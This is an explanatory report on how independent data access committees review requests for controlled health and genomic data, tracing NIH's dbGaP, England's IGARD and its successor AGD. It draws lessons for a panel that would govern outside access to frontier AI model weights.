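# Independent data access committees in health and genomics research, and what they offer a panel for access to AI model weights

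## What a data access committee is

A data access committee reviews requests to use controlled research data and either decides them or advises the organisation that holds the data. That organisation, the data holder, is legally answerable for any release. The researcher or institution that asks for access is the applicant. The data include hospital records, genetic archives, biobanks and the results of drug trials. Committees have no standard form. *Achieving Procedural Parity in Managing Access to Genomic and Related Health Data*, based on answers from committee members around the world, describes committees of one or more members, often responsible for several data sets. Standard procedures for their reviews are recent.

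### Data that are neither open nor closed

Researchers sequenced genomes for *Genetic variants in recurrent euploid pregnancy loss*, a study of repeated miscarriage, and deposited the results in the Database of Genotypes and Phenotypes (dbGaP). The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, runs dbGaP as its genetic archive. The paper includes the summary findings, but researchers who want the sequences themselves have to apply for them.

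Cheah and Piasecki (2020) point out in *Data Access Committees* that sharing such data lets a second team check the first team's results or draw new hypotheses from the same records, and that reuse respects the altruism of the people who gave the data. But removing names from openly published data does not reliably hide people's identities, since data scientists have repeatedly re-identified individuals by linking supposedly anonymous records to other public data. Cheah and Piasecki find little evidence that re-identification has harmed particular individuals. They worry more about groups, because a finding about one ethnic minority or one district can add to stigma or help an insurer to discriminate, even if nobody identifies a single participant.

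Participants' consent also limits what a data holder may do, because people who agreed to one kind of research did not agree to every other kind. To avoid this problem from the start, the geneticist George Church proposed in *Public Access to Genome-Wide Data* (Church, Heeney and colleagues, 2009), a set of five viewpoints, that studies stop promising anonymity, recruit only volunteers who accept full disclosure and score 100% on a test of the consent form, and then publish everything. That could work for new studies, but it doesn't help people who already gave samples under a narrower promise, and their data fill most of the older archives.

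### One request from start to finish

dbGaP shows the usual sequence. NIH (2007) laid down most of the steps in its first policy for such data, and NIH (2026) described much the same path in a notice of March 2026.

Before anyone applies for access, the institution that deposits the data certifies that sharing them fits the participants' consent and states which uses the consent rules out. These restrictions are called data use limitations. For example, some dbGaP participants agreed only to research by not-for-profit bodies, and *Consent Codes* gives NIH's standard label for their data as "not-for-profit use only".

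The applicant then describes the proposed research and names the people who will handle the data. An official at the applicant's institution must co-sign. NIH estimates that the form takes the researcher 45 minutes and the official 30. It expects about 1,120 researchers to file four requests each per year, or nearly 4,500 in total.

The committee compares the request with the data use limitations. Under the 2007 policy, it also considers whether the use is scientifically and ethically appropriate, and it consults other experts if the request raises a concern about privacy or about risk to a population. For the miscarriage data, a reply typically takes several weeks. Some data holders shorten the wait with precedents, which are types of request that the committee has already reviewed and staff can now approve. For example, if a committee has cleared ten years of hospital records for a cancer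 study, staff might add an eleventh year without sending the request back to the committee.

A data sharing agreement binds the approved applicant to stated purposes and safeguards. NIH's version is the Data Use Certification, which the applicant signs as part of the request. Under the 2007 terms, researchers must use the data only for the approved research. They must not try to identify participants, sell the data, or share it with anyone not listed in the request. They must also report violations to the committee and submit a progress report every year.

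Access can take two forms. In the older form, the researcher receives a copy of the data, which is hard to take back. When a participant withdraws consent, NIH's policy provides for removing the record from future releases, but not for retrieving data that researchers already have. The newer form is a secure data environment, where approved researchers analyse the data on the holder's system without taking a copy of the records. Understanding Patient Data, a UK organisation that explains to the public how health records are used, describes a plan to route all outside access to patient data in England through a network of these environments.

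Finally the researcher either renews the project or closes it out, with another form and another signature from the institution's official.

### Where the committees came from

Genetic data was at first released openly. The Human Genome Project put its sequences on the web for anyone to use, and *Data sharing policy design for consortia* (Kaye and Hawkins, 2014) traces this policy to the Bermuda Principles of 1996. Privacy depended on removing names and other labels from the data. In 2004, according to *Open Access Data Sharing in Genomic Research*, Lin and colleagues showed that 30 to 80 single nucleotide polymorphisms (SNPs, the single positions at which people's DNA commonly differs) are enough to identify one individual. In 2006, NIH set up dbGaP as a controlled-access archive.

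Genome-wide association studies scan the whole genome in many people to find variants that are more common in those with a disease. These studies are expensive, and comparing them adds to their value, so NIH wanted the data stored in one place and shared widely. Its 2007 policy, in force from January 2008, made study descriptions and summary results public but required a data access committee's approval for access to individual records. NIH had received 196 written comments in its public consultation, and some commenters feared that police, employers or insurers might obtain the data under freedom of information law. NIH replied that it would refuse such requests for unredacted data sets, but conceded that it was already technically feasible to identify people from the raw data.

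Summary results seemed safe, because they give only the frequency of each genetic variant across a whole group. Homer, Szelinger and colleagues (2008), in *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures*, showed that they were not. The method had a forensic purpose: to tell whether a known person's DNA is present in a mixture from many people. At each SNP it takes three numbers: the frequency of one variant in the person (*Y*, which can only be 0, 0.5 or 1), in the mixture (*M*) and in a reference population of similar ancestry (*P*). It then computes

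*D* = |*Y* − *P*| − |*Y* − *M*|

which is positive when the person is closer to the mixture than to the reference population.

Suppose a person carries two copies of a variant, so *Y* is 1, and the variant's frequency in the reference population is 0.50. Pooling that person with 99 typical people raises the pool's frequency to 0.505, so *D* is 0.005. A shift at one SNP proves nothing, because chance differences between groups of this size are several times larger. Over hundreds of thousands of SNPs, though, the chance differences tend to cancel out while the person's contribution adds up. The test statistic divides the average of *D* by its standard error (its standard deviation over the square root of the number of SNPs), so a hundred times as many SNPs make the signal ten times as strong.

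Homer and colleagues tested this on laboratory mixtures of known composition. In the mixtures of more than 40 people, they identified every contributor they tested for, with no false positives, even when each had supplied only about 0.15% to 0.25% of the DNA. In two-person mixtures, they could detect a person's DNA from a parent's genotype alone.

A published table of variant frequencies can be used in place of the mixture. Anyone who has a person's detailed genotype from another source can test whether that person was among the patients in a disease study, and so learn their diagnosis. The main limit on the attack is that it requires that genotype. The statistician Bruce Weir, another contributor to the collection by Church and colleagues, summarised follow-up work that showed other limits. In that work, the test seldom misidentified outsiders as members but could miss real members, and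 it worked best on small studies with many SNPs.

NIH removed the pooled files from its public databases on 25 August 2008 (NIH, 2008), four days before the paper's publication date, and the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, also closed public access. In its fact sheet *Modifications to Genome-Wide Association Studies (GWAS) Data Access* (2008), NIH called its action pre-emptive. It thought detailed genotypes were unlikely, for the time being, to begin circulating outside research, and it said that researchers might still get the pooled files through the committees.

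In November 2018, NIH decided to reopen most summary results, more than ten years after it had taken only days to restrict them. NIH's *Access to Genomic Summary Results* explains that journals and other databases had gone on publishing such results, and that NIH knew of no case in which anyone had matched a person to a study, apart from research meant to show that it could happen. The lack of known cases is less reassuring than it seems, because someone who matched a neighbour to a study would have little reason to announce it. Open access was to begin in May 2019, according to the *Directors Report* (2019) from NHGRI, NIH's genome institute. Results that the submitting institution marks as sensitive stay under controlled access. In December 2025, NIH (2025) invited comments on a proposal to settle which data its sharing policies should keep under controlled access.

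### Ethics review and accreditation

A research ethics committee, called an institutional review board in the United States, reviews how a study will affect participants and whether they understand what they are agreeing to. A data access committee reviews requests to reuse existing data. Cheah and Piasecki argue that these roles should stay separate, with data access committees leaving the methods and statistics of new research to ethics reviewers. They also think the committees should treat applicants as possible collaborators, because reuse poses few risks to participants other than breaches of privacy and harm to groups. They draw on their experience running such a committee at a tropical medicine research unit. Their argument excludes records of routine care, and such light review is harder to justify when patients never agreed to any research.

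The division is also less clear in practice. Under its 2007 policy, NIH told its committees to consider scientific merit and required ethics approval from any applicant who held identifying information about the participants.

Accreditation is a way to vet researchers. In the same 2009 collection, the Public Population Project in Genomics, an international body, proposed a scheme in which scientists would prove their institutional status once, instead of to every archive. They would then receive a permit and join a public or internal registry of users. Anyone who broke the rules would lose access to all participating databases. But a permit would not establish whether an accredited scientist's new project on alcoholism, for example, fits what the volunteers in a heart study agreed to.

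### Powers and members

A data holder may lawfully reject the advice of an advisory committee. One such committee, the Independent Group Advising on the Release of Data, made recommendations to NHS Digital, which held England's national health service data until 2023. A deciding committee's approval or refusal settles the request. Under NIH's *Charge to the Data Access Committees*, for example, the agency's committees "approve or disapprove all requests" for the data in their care.

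An independent member is someone the data holder does not employ, such as a university lawyer on a hospital's committee. A lay member brings the view of patients or the public rather than professional expertise. An outside statistician would therefore be independent but not lay. *The EuRRECa Project as a Model for Data Access and Governance Policies* describes a European rare disease project whose committee includes patient representatives.

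Researchers disagree about how independent a committee needs to be. Shabani, Dyke and colleagues (2015), in *Controlled Access under Review*, warn that researchers who produced the data may use a seat on the committee to withhold them from rivals. Cheah and Piasecki accept that danger and would add some independent members, but they prefer a committee that belongs to the institution. They argue that institutions share more readily when they make the final decision, and that it is unclear to whom a fully independent committee would answer. Their argument assumes that the main problem is reluctance to share. A data holder may also have reasons to release too much or to favour some applicants, and in those cases its power to make the final decision needs a check.

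Five questions bring out how one committee differs from another:

1. Who sits on it? *Access Governance for Biobanks*, a comparison of European biobanks, found no set formula for membership, and often nobody to represent participants or the public.
2. Who appoints and pays the members? An outsider whom the data holder chooses, pays and can drop is less free than the word "independent" suggests.
3. Does the committee decide or advise? Advice restrains a data holder only so far as the holder follows it or has to explain why it did not.
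4. What does the data holder publish? A full decision record sets out the request, the committee's view, its reasons and the outcome. NIH's 2007 policy provided for a public list of approved users and their research, and a list of approvals tells the reader nothing about refusals.
5. What happens after approval? Church doubted that a signature on a legal form guarantees anything. NIH's 2007 terms leave it to researchers to report their own violations, whereas NHS England, which took over NHS Digital's role, audits recipients and may stop sending data to those in breach.

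Model weights are the learned numbers that make up an AI model, and anyone with a copy can run and alter the model. A developer that gives some outside researchers access to the weights of a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time) risks losing control of a copy, as a holder of patient data does, although no patient's consent is involved. Someone therefore has to judge the access requests, and the same five questions apply to whoever does.

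## NHS Digital's IGARD, 2017 to 2023

The Independent Group Advising on the Release of Data (IGARD) advised NHS Digital on requests for patient data from 1 February 2017 until 1 February 2023, when NHS Digital merged into NHS England. It had no statutory basis, and NHS Digital made the decisions. The group met about 44 times a year and published its minutes. The last set, IGARD's *Minutes of meeting held via videoconference 26 January 2023* (2023), has a closure report attached. NHS England then set up a successor to build on the group's work (NHS England, *Who are AGD and what do they do*).

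### The Partridge review

Between April 2005 and March 2013, the NHS Information Centre, a public body, collected health records in England and released some to outside organisations. Its successor, the Health and Social Care Information Centre (HSCIC), became NHS Digital in 2016. In February 2014, Parliament's Health Select Committee raised concerns about the Information Centre's releases. The public had also learned that an actuarial body had received data, and many people believed that insurers could easily get medical records. HSCIC's board asked Sir Nick Partridge, one of its non-executive directors, to lead a review, and he commissioned the accountancy firm PwC to examine the files. PwC's *Data Release Review* (2014) covered all eight years of the Information Centre's existence.

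*Review of data releases by the NHS Information Centre* (Partridge, 2014) covered 3,059 releases that carried some risk of identifying people. Universities received 879 of them and private companies 588. In two cases, the files did not show who had received the data.

For the first four years a contractor, Northgate, managed releases of Hospital Episode Statistics, the national data on hospital care. The accountants found some form of agreement for every Northgate release they sampled, but no evidence that Northgate had asked the Information Centre's permission and no confirmation that the right committee had approved any of these releases. After the Information Centre took the work back in 2009, about 10% of the sampled releases still lacked full records. In 2014, nine research studies were receiving official death data without an approval that the Office for National Statistics required,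 and HSCIC suspended them.

Partridge noted that no individual had ever complained of a breach and that the accountants had found no malfeasance. The lack of complaints is weak reassurance, since patients had little means of knowing where their records had gone. The accountants also told him that the failings were not systemic. *Patching HSCIC's holes* (2014), a press release issued the same day by the privacy campaign group medConfidential, called them "systemic failures". The campaigners' description fits the Northgate years better, because the problem appeared in the whole sample. Partridge concluded that nobody could be sure all the data had gone to appropriate uses.

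He made nine recommendations, including that HSCIC should run one process for all releases, audit the recipients, check that they had deleted data when their agreements ended, and document and publish every decision. He also asked HSCIC to find a technical way to give access to data without sending it out.

### Replacing the Data Access Advisory Group

HSCIC already had a committee, the Data Access Advisory Group (DAAG). According to HSCIC's *Addendum to the review of data releases*, it had sat inside the Information Centre from September 2010. A spokesperson told UKAuthority that DAAG advised only on hospital episode and mental health data, whereas IGARD would cover all the data that NHS Digital disseminated (*IGARD takes over from DAAG with a brief to improve accountability*).

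As a stopgap after the review, HSCIC added independent members to DAAG, whose existing members were staff. The board also promised seats for patients and the public in HSCIC's *Review of data releases made by the NHS Information Centre*. In March 2015, HSCIC announced that a new body would replace both DAAG and a separate group that reviewed requests for GP data. Digital Health's *Data advisory group to disband* (2015) reported that members of the GP data group feared political pressure on a review process that was not independent enough, and worried that ethical questions would be overlooked.

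Respondents to HSCIC's public consultation that summer wanted lay members and openly appointed members who did not work for the data holder. Many also complained that data were hard to get and that the organisation was too "risk averse". The board said it would deal with the second complaint itself, because the new group would only advise. When IGARD began, the public therefore wanted more scrutiny and applicants wanted less delay, but IGARD did not control most of the process that caused the delay.

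### Members, pay and appointment

The group started with an independent chair, six specialists and three lay members. Chris Carrigan, the first chair, specialised in cancer data, and the six specialists' fields included clinical ethics and military health. Three of the six came from DAAG, according to HTN's *NHS Digital launches IGARD*. Members served as individuals and did not represent an employer or a profession.

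NHS Digital recruited IGARD's members openly and hired them as outside contractors, usually for three and a half years including handovers, with the option to extend. It paid the chair £650 a day, specialists £500 and lay members £350, and never changed those rates. The budget for 2022–23 was £497,517, of which about £366,000 went on members' time and expenses. Two NHS Digital staff formed the secretariat. The chair reported to NHS Digital's board through its Senior Information Risk Owner (SIRO), the official accountable for information risk.

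NHS Digital's *Our governance* describes the group as independent but "hosted by NHS Digital". That is fair, since NHS Digital chose and paid the members. There is little sign in the minutes that this made them timid.

By January 2023 the group had nine members. Three of its six specialists were GPs, because NHS Digital had recruited in 2019 with a planned national collection of GP records in mind. The other three were an ethicist and two academics. The three lay members were Kirsty Irvine, who had joined as a lay member in 2017 and was now chair, and two others. For much of its existence the group had fewer lay members. One resigned in late 2019, and NHS Digital delayed replacing her. Another left in March 2020. For the next two years, which included most of the pandemic, Maria Clark was the only lay member apart from the chair.

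### From application to decision

Applicants first worked with staff at NHS Digital's Data Access Request Service. The application had to state which data the applicant wanted, who would handle them, how long the project would run, how it would benefit health or care and whether anyone could make money from it. From May 2019, staff assessed applications against published standards for areas such as security, legal basis and expected benefits. NHS Digital used part of each application's text in its public register of data uses, so IGARD checked applications for plain English as well as for legal and ethical issues.

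Senior staff could approve a request themselves if it matched a precedent. They could not use most precedents for new applications, for substantial changes such as a new purpose, or for an applicant's first request after a serious breach. But under the "SIRO precedent", the SIRO could approve any application without review, provided he told the group at its next meeting.

Other requests went to the group, which concentrated on those that were novel, contentious or likely to have wider repercussions. Members received the papers on a Friday afternoon for a meeting the following Thursday. An average meeting covered six applications or briefing papers and 63 supporting documents, such as consent forms and ethics approvals. IGARD calculated that a member had about 55 seconds to read each page. It assumed a reading speed of 130 words a minute, at which a 500-word page takes nearly four minutes.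 Members must therefore have skimmed or skipped some pages, or worked unpaid.

At the meeting, an NHS Digital staff member presented the application. Discussion took about 40 minutes, twice the time allowed when the group's agendas were longer. The group then reached one of several outcomes. The examples here come from IGARD's *Minutes of meeting held via videoconference 1 December 2022* (2022), when the group considered seven applications.

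| Outcome | What followed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Recommend approval, with amendments | NHS Digital dealt with the changes, and the recommendation did not depend on them | Our Future Health, a research programme, could send 12 million invitations but should state how much commercial funding it had |
| Recommend approval, subject to a condition | The recommendation held only once the group or its chair judged the change satisfactory | IQVIA, a health data company, had to justify keeping hospital records and set out a plan for deleting them |
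| Defer | The application had to come back | Archus, a consultancy new to NHS data, had not explained why it needed six years of national hospital records |
| Unable to recommend | The applicant could appeal | None that day |
| Advice only | The applicant could revise the plan before a full review | University College London planned a birth cohort study with home visits to new mothers |

The birth cohort request shows the value of early advice. Researchers planned to visit women who had recently given birth unless the women opted out. Members worried that the mothers might mistake the visitors for health visitors or social workers and feel obliged to consent, and they pointed out the risk to families living with domestic violence. They also found that draft letters to the families said the group had approved the opt-out method. The group recorded in the minutes that it had never seen the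 method before.

NHS Digital made the decision after the meeting. If it did not follow the group's advice, the SIRO had to tell the group, and the minutes would record this. The group had to publish its minutes within ten days.

NHS Digital was also responsible for audits and breaches after approval, but IGARD looked at them too. In January 2023, it reviewed a request from the body that plans health services in north-east London. A company not named in that body's earlier agreement had processed 2.5 million people's data on servers in the Netherlands. Members noticed that NHS Digital's data protection officer had not finished filling in the breach form, and that it was unclear whether anyone had properly deleted the data. They recommended approval but asked for written proof that the data had been destroyed.

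### One application: the ORION-4 trial

At its last meeting, on 26 January 2023, the group reviewed nine applications and recommended approving all of them with amendments. One was from the University of Oxford for ORION-4, a trial of inclisiran, an injected cholesterol drug. Oxford wanted identifiable demographic data and records of medicines dispensed outside hospital. The trial was still recruiting and was expected to enrol about 12,000 participants, all with their consent.

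The group accepted that the consent forms covered this use. It then asked for changes, some of substance and some of wording:

- Oxford appeared as the only data controller, the organisation legally responsible for how the data are used. But Harvard researchers and a company since bought by Novartis had helped to design the trial, and the company was a co-sponsor. The group wanted NHS Digital to confirm in the application that it had satisfied itself on this point.
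- The application stated that extra revenue for Novartis was not the trial's primary purpose. The group wanted this removed as incorrect for a commercial company, and wanted the commercial interest set out more fully.
- Oxford had asked for a three-year agreement although it expected its results by the end of 2023. It had to justify the length.
- The text gave five years as the time for which Oxford would keep the data. The correct figure was 25.
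- Oxford had to describe how it had involved patients and the public, or how it planned to.
- The text described a comparison with "non-study medications". The trial in fact used a matching placebo.

The group also advised Oxford to tell participants, perhaps in a newsletter, that it would receive their addresses and GP details. The group recorded a risk for NHS Digital that the data protection regulator might disagree about who the controller was.

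A member of the public can see from this record who asked for what, which weaknesses the group found and what it wanted done. The attendance list shows that six of the nine members took part. The minutes also show that the group asked NHS Digital in August 2022 to change how its applications explain the role of sponsors, and that it was still asking five months later.

The minutes attribute every view to the group as a whole, so nobody outside can tell whether the lay member and the GPs disagreed. They do not include the application or the consent forms, which a reader would need in order to check the group's judgement. Because the changes were amendments and not conditions, the group did not have to see them again, even though one altered the stated retention period fivefold. The minutes also fall short of a full decision record because they do not give the outcome. A reader has to look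 in NHS Digital's register to find out whether Oxford received the data, and on what terms.

### Refusals, and approvals without the group

IGARD reviewed 1,719 applications in six years and recommended approval, with or without conditions, for 77% of them. In its final year it reviewed 214, and the figure rose to 84%. It counted an application again each time it came back, so the totals exceed the number of separate projects.

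IGARD gives a fuller breakdown for February 2017 to April 2021. The group declined to recommend approval in 5% of cases. In another 11.5%, it deferred the application or could not reach a recommendation because it lacked information, time or members. A further 5.5% came for advice, were withdrawn or ran out of time, and it supported the remaining 78%. The refusal rate alone understates the group's influence because applicants who met a condition or returned after a deferral count as successes.

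More requests went through the precedent route than through the group. Between March 2020 and December 2022, the group checked 191 applications that staff had approved by precedent, around 15% of the total, which implies nearly 1,300 such approvals, or about 450 a year. The secretariat's manager picked the cases at random. The group judged that staff had applied the precedent wrongly in 52 of the 191 (27%), and its reviewers reported significant issues in 85%. The group was not a neutral judge of a system designed to bypass it, and a misapplied precedent does not mean the release was improper. Even so, if the sample was typical, staff applied precedents wrongly in about 350 cases.

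NHS Digital rejected the group's advice "on occasion", according to the closure report, which gives no total. The minutes record individual cases. In August 2022 the group backed a daily flow of hospital data to NHS England, subject to a condition. In November the SIRO approved the flow before the group had confirmed that the condition was met, apparently because of an internal error at NHS Digital. At the last meeting, members learned that the SIRO had approved three research applications that had never had a full review. They thought one of the applications named the wrong legal basis.

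The most serious dispute concerned RECOVERY, Oxford's large trial of COVID-19 treatments. IGARD's *Minutes of meeting held via videoconference 14 October 2021* (2021) set out both sides. In April 2021, NHS Digital had used the SIRO precedent to let the trial share data with regulators and the manufacturers of the treatments. The March 2020 information sheet had told patients that only the study's doctors, its coordinating staff and regulators could look at their information. NHS Digital argued that the trial had used "layered" consent, in which a short sheet for acutely ill people refers them to a longer privacy notice, and that manufacturers would not be able to identify anyone from the data. IGARD replied that a later layer may add detail but not contradict the first. IGARD was right about the wording of the sheet, but manufacturers already had the data, so it could only suggest that the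 trial inform its ethics committee, consult patients and write to participants.

The SIRO did not always use his power fully. In November 2022, Our Future Health asked urgently to raise its invitations from 3 million to 12 million. The deputy SIRO allowed 5 million and insisted that the group review the rest. The group completed its review within about a week and supported all 12 million.

### Complaints of delay

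Applicants had complained about delays before IGARD existed, and still had reason to complain in 2023. IGARD acknowledged that most applications took "many months", though its closure report gives no average or breakdown by stage.

Members argued that little of this was their doing. They usually saw an application only after staff had worked on it, and they gave a recommendation within a week of receiving the papers. They blamed NHS Digital's difficulty in recruiting and keeping experienced staff, and noted that well-prepared applications went through much faster. They also defended some of the burden, arguing that the law and ethics of health data are complicated and that the public expects firm rules. Sometimes they favoured more sharing, suggesting, for example, that a study of mothers' and babies' health should receive more data than it had asked for.

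A one-week review cannot account for a wait of many months, but the group's one-week figure leaves out the time a file spent back with staff and the applicant after a deferral or a condition. The group conceded that checking conditions between meetings had become slower and may have lengthened the wait for complex requests. About 85% of those checks concerned research.

Some of IGARD's requests were easier to justify than others. In January 2023, researchers studying chronic cough planned to keep identifiable records until October 2026, although they had told patients they would keep them until 2025. IGARD held them to 2025. At the same meeting, it objected to the word "hugely" in a breast cancer study's account of its benefits and asked two other applicants to update the expiry date of Amazon's security assurance. Staff could have caught those points beforehand. IGARD had so much to get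 through that day that it checked no precedent approvals.

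## NHS England's Advisory Group for Data, since 2023

NHS England took over NHS Digital's data and legal duties when the two merged in February 2023. Soon afterwards, it told an advisory panel that the merger had created a "single, central authority" for digital technology and data in the NHS, as an earlier review by Laura Wade-Gery had recommended. Panel members were disappointed that the merger was not a full item on their agenda.

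Before the merger, NHS Digital collected patient data and released them to others, including NHS England, which plans and funds health services. The merger ended this useful separation, because NHS England then both held the data and wanted to use them. A committee that dealt only with outside applicants would have overlooked the user with the easiest access, so NHS England's new committee, the Advisory Group for Data (AGD), advises on access by NHS England's own staff as well as on external requests.

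### The statutory guidance

In May 2023 the Secretary of State for Health and Social Care issued guidance on how NHS England should protect the data, using a power in the Health and Social Care Act 2012. The Department of Health and Social Care's *NHS England’s protection of patient data* (2023) calls for a data advisory group on these terms:

- Independent members should form the majority of the group, and also of the members involved whenever it acts collectively. One of them should chair it.
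- The independent members should include lay members and specialists in fields such as law, ethics, research and clinical practice. The guidance sets no minimum number of lay members.
- Three seats go to NHS England's staff. They represent the Data Protection Officer, who monitors compliance with data protection law, the Caldicott Guardian, who is responsible for the confidentiality of patient information, and the data and analytics function.
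- The group answers to the SIRO, whose representative should attend every meeting.
- NHS England should publish minutes with at least a summary of the advice on each request, though it may withhold sensitive matters. Members who disagree with the group can have their dissent recorded if they ask.

The staff seats were a change from IGARD, whose members all came from outside NHS Digital. The data and analytics seat is the most awkward of the three, because that function includes the staff who process outside requests.

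The Department was stricter about internal access. NHS England must review its own staff's requests for identifiable data as rigorously as it reviews external ones, and it should take the group's advice on the procedures. It should also publish a register of internal uses and separate the people who use the data from those who give assurance about that use.

For the same reason, the SIRO should not normally have significant responsibility for using patient data. Yet in early 2024 the SIRO was also NHS England's national director for vaccinations and screening, according to NHS England's *Advisory Group for Data (AGD)* (2024), the minutes of a meeting on 14 March. The guidance permits this overlap if NHS England has a policy for managing the conflict, but the group still reported to an executive whose screening programmes depended on patient records.

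Under the 2012 Act, NHS England must "have regard to" the guidance. English courts generally take such a duty to mean that a public body must consider the guidance properly and have good reasons for departing from it. NHS England would therefore be open to legal challenge if it ignored the guidance, but it could lawfully make different arrangements if it could justify them.

That duty covers the guidance but not AGD's advice. The Department states that NHS England must have regard to the advice of the Confidentiality Advisory Group, a national body that considers uses of patient records without consent. It states only that NHS England will seek AGD's advice. AGD's advice has less legal weight than the Confidentiality Advisory Group's.

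### The interim period

AGD met for more than a year without agreed terms of reference. On 30 March 2023, the SIRO's representative told attendees that they could not meet under the draft terms until these were approved (NHS England, 2023). The representative later proposed working rules at the start of meetings, and attendees accepted them. NHS England (2024) restated these rules on 1 February 2024, and they were still in use six weeks later. Kirsty Irvine, IGARD's last chair, chaired the meetings at NHS England's request, and NHS England published the advice. Its staff joined the discussion but were not formally part of any consensus. The permanent rules make staff full members, so in this respect outsiders had more control under the temporary rules.

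The group's reviews were much like IGARD's. On 14 March 2024, for example, it considered a study of a blood test for several types of cancer, run by the company GRAIL and the University of Oxford. Participants had agreed to 12 months of follow-up, and the researchers wanted another 12. The group thought it best to ask surviving participants for fresh consent, and ruled out an opt-out because the original consent was so recent and specific. For those who had died, the researchers would need another legal basis. At the same meeting, the group reviewed one by one 25 new projects proposed for a long-running Bristol birth study, and would not support the application until the university dealt with several gaps.

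By then more than nine months had passed since the guidance, and the terms of reference had reached draft 0.16. Members complained that they had never seen the "clearly understood risk management framework" mentioned in the guidance. NHS England told them to use its existing standards and precedents, but they thought the guidance meant something separate. Lord Hunt had already raised the matter in the House of Lords in June 2023. The Department of Health and Social Care said NHS England would agree a framework once the permanent group was in place.

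On 12 July 2023, the Data, Digital and Technology Committee of NHS England's board concluded that the Advisory Group for Data (AGD) should be audited to ensure that its decisions "are proportionate and are not unnecessarily disruptive to delivery and transformation". A member of the House of Lords asked how this fitted with a minister's assurance that the merger would not weaken the protection of data. The Department of Health and Social Care replied that AGD was central to maintaining that protection, and that the department did not intend to set NHS England any criteria beyond those in the guidance.

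The committee's test checks only whether advisers hold up useful work. A data holder may reasonably check this, and applicants had complained of delay in IGARD's time. But a group that let through requests it should have stopped would pass easily, because it would disrupt nothing. The committee also belonged to an organisation that now wanted the data for its own programmes.

AGD's members also objected, as another question in the Lords set out. In January 2024 they complained that nobody had told them when their draft terms went to the committee, or what it had said about the terms. They also thought the committee's minutes suggested a misunderstanding of their advisory role. The Department of Health and Social Care answered that it had not discussed the committee's meeting with NHS England. In reply to a further question, it said NHS England would show the group the next draft before ratification.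 The chair received draft 0.16 on 23 February 2024.

People outside the group were also confused about its role. In March 2024, members found papers that described NHS England as seeking AGD's "approval", and asked staff to change the word to "advice".

By 23 May 2024, a year after the guidance, NHS England's website was directing readers to the terms of reference.

### Members and the quorum

NHS England's web page *Advisory Group for Data (AGD) members*, from April 2026, lists eight independent members, including the chair and two lay members, and three members of staff. Minutes from June 2026 list a ninth independent member, a statistician.

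Independent members do not "otherwise hold substantive employment contracts" with NHS England, according to its *Roles and responsibilities of Advisory Group for Data (AGD) members*. The word "otherwise" allows for the contracts under which NHS England pays them for this work. In March 2024 those were zero-hours contracts, paid through the payroll, whereas IGARD's members had been outside contractors. Members got a 5% pay rise that month and objected to the continuing gap between lay and specialist rates. NHS England said it was reviewing the rates.

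Lay members may be patients, research participants, unpaid carers or service users, or people with experience of public engagement or advocacy. This last group can include people who know the system well. One of the two lay members, Jenny Westaway, declared in June 2025 that she had dealt with a proposal through her role with the National Data Guardian, the official watchdog for health data.

A quorum is five members, including at least three independents and two of the three staff. The SIRO's representative must also attend. In "exceptional circumstances" the chair and the representative may agree to go ahead without a quorum, provided this is recorded in the minutes. NHS England's *Advisory Group for Data (AGD)* (2025), the minutes of 26 June 2025, quotes the rule in full and shows how the independents can lose their majority under it. Three independents outnumber two staff, but if the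 third member of staff attends, the numbers are equal and the meeting is still quorate. This happened for part of one item that day. The SIRO's representative offered to have one member of staff sit out any vote, and someone suggested an annual count of the meetings at which independents were not in the majority.

Later that day the group discussed one request with no staff members present and another with only one present throughout. The SIRO's representative missed part of the discussion of a third. None of the three discussions had a quorum. Eight weeks earlier, the group had considered several items without the representative, again under the clause for exceptional circumstances (NHS England, 2025). In October 2025 the remedy for equal numbers of staff and independent members also failed. For several items, no staff member could sit out without leaving too few staff for a quorum, so the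 independent members could not have a majority of votes (NHS England, 2025).

Votes matter less in a group that works mainly by consensus, but an objection is easier to press when most people in the discussion do not work for the data holder. This is presumably why the Department asked for independent members to be a majority at meetings as well as in the membership.

### The meeting of 4 June 2026

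Four independent members and two staff attended AGD's meeting on 4 June 2026, held by video and scheduled for 9am to 4pm. The minutes, NHS England's *Advisory Group for Data (AGD)* (2026), record advice on five external requests. For each request, staff asked the group a set of questions, and members could add their own points.

| Applicant | Request | Advice | Main concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarivate, an analytics company | New access for a product called European Procedure Finder | Against | Broad demand for data; unclear benefit to health care in England and Wales |
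| University College London | More data for a study of mothers in family court cases, which now covers children too | Against | Outdated public information; unclear whether the data could identify people |
| Johnson & Johnson's medical technology business | New access for a study of fairness in access to treatment | Against | Very broad purpose; doubtful claim that the company would not benefit commercially |
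| University of Liverpool | New access to records of newborn examinations | Address the group's points before release | Unclear whether the work was audit or research |
| Beamtree, which supplies data dashboards to NHS trusts | Changes to an existing agreement | Address the group's points before release | Broad purpose; no answer on ethics approval |

Staff already thought that Clarivate's request failed NHS England's standard for commercial uses, and when they asked the group, it agreed. The company would have analysed the data in a secure data environment, but members still wanted a reason for each data set. They also wanted to know what benefit had come from the summary tables Clarivate had already received.

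The University College London request was a harder case. The study was before IGARD or AGD for the fourth time since 2020. Members called the work important and accepted that the extra data were justified, but they could not tell which fields the researchers wanted, so they could not judge whether the data would identify anyone. They worried about "jigsaw identification", in which someone identifies people by combining the records with other information, in this case public information about family courts. The university had consulted patients and the public only about the study's first phase. The group urged NHS England to find out whether the team could move into the secure data environment, and if so to agree a plan within three months and complete the move in about 18 months.

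Johnson & Johnson had offered its general privacy notice instead of one specific to the study, and proposed to consult patient groups for unrelated conditions. Members told the company to start with one focused example. The SIRO's representative said he would seek further advice before either this request or the university's went ahead, so for these two applicants "advised against" had much the same effect as IGARD's deferral.

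NHS England was partly responsible for the weakness in the Liverpool case. Nobody had given the group the usual briefing on the newborn data, so members added a caveat that they were advising on a data set they did not know. They also noticed that the lead researcher had an advisory role at NHS England and asked whether he was designing the work in that role.

Beamtree had left a question about ethics approval unanswered since June 2025. It also wanted to extend access to "worldwide", only so that one employee in Australia could use the data. Staff were already auditing whether access under the existing agreement had stayed within England and Wales.

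Claire Delaney-Pope, the information governance specialist, left the meeting for the Beamtree discussion because of a past professional link with the company. That left three independent members and two staff, exactly a quorum. She also had a link to the University College London request, through her job at a London NHS trust, but she stayed for that discussion after the group agreed that the link did not disqualify her.

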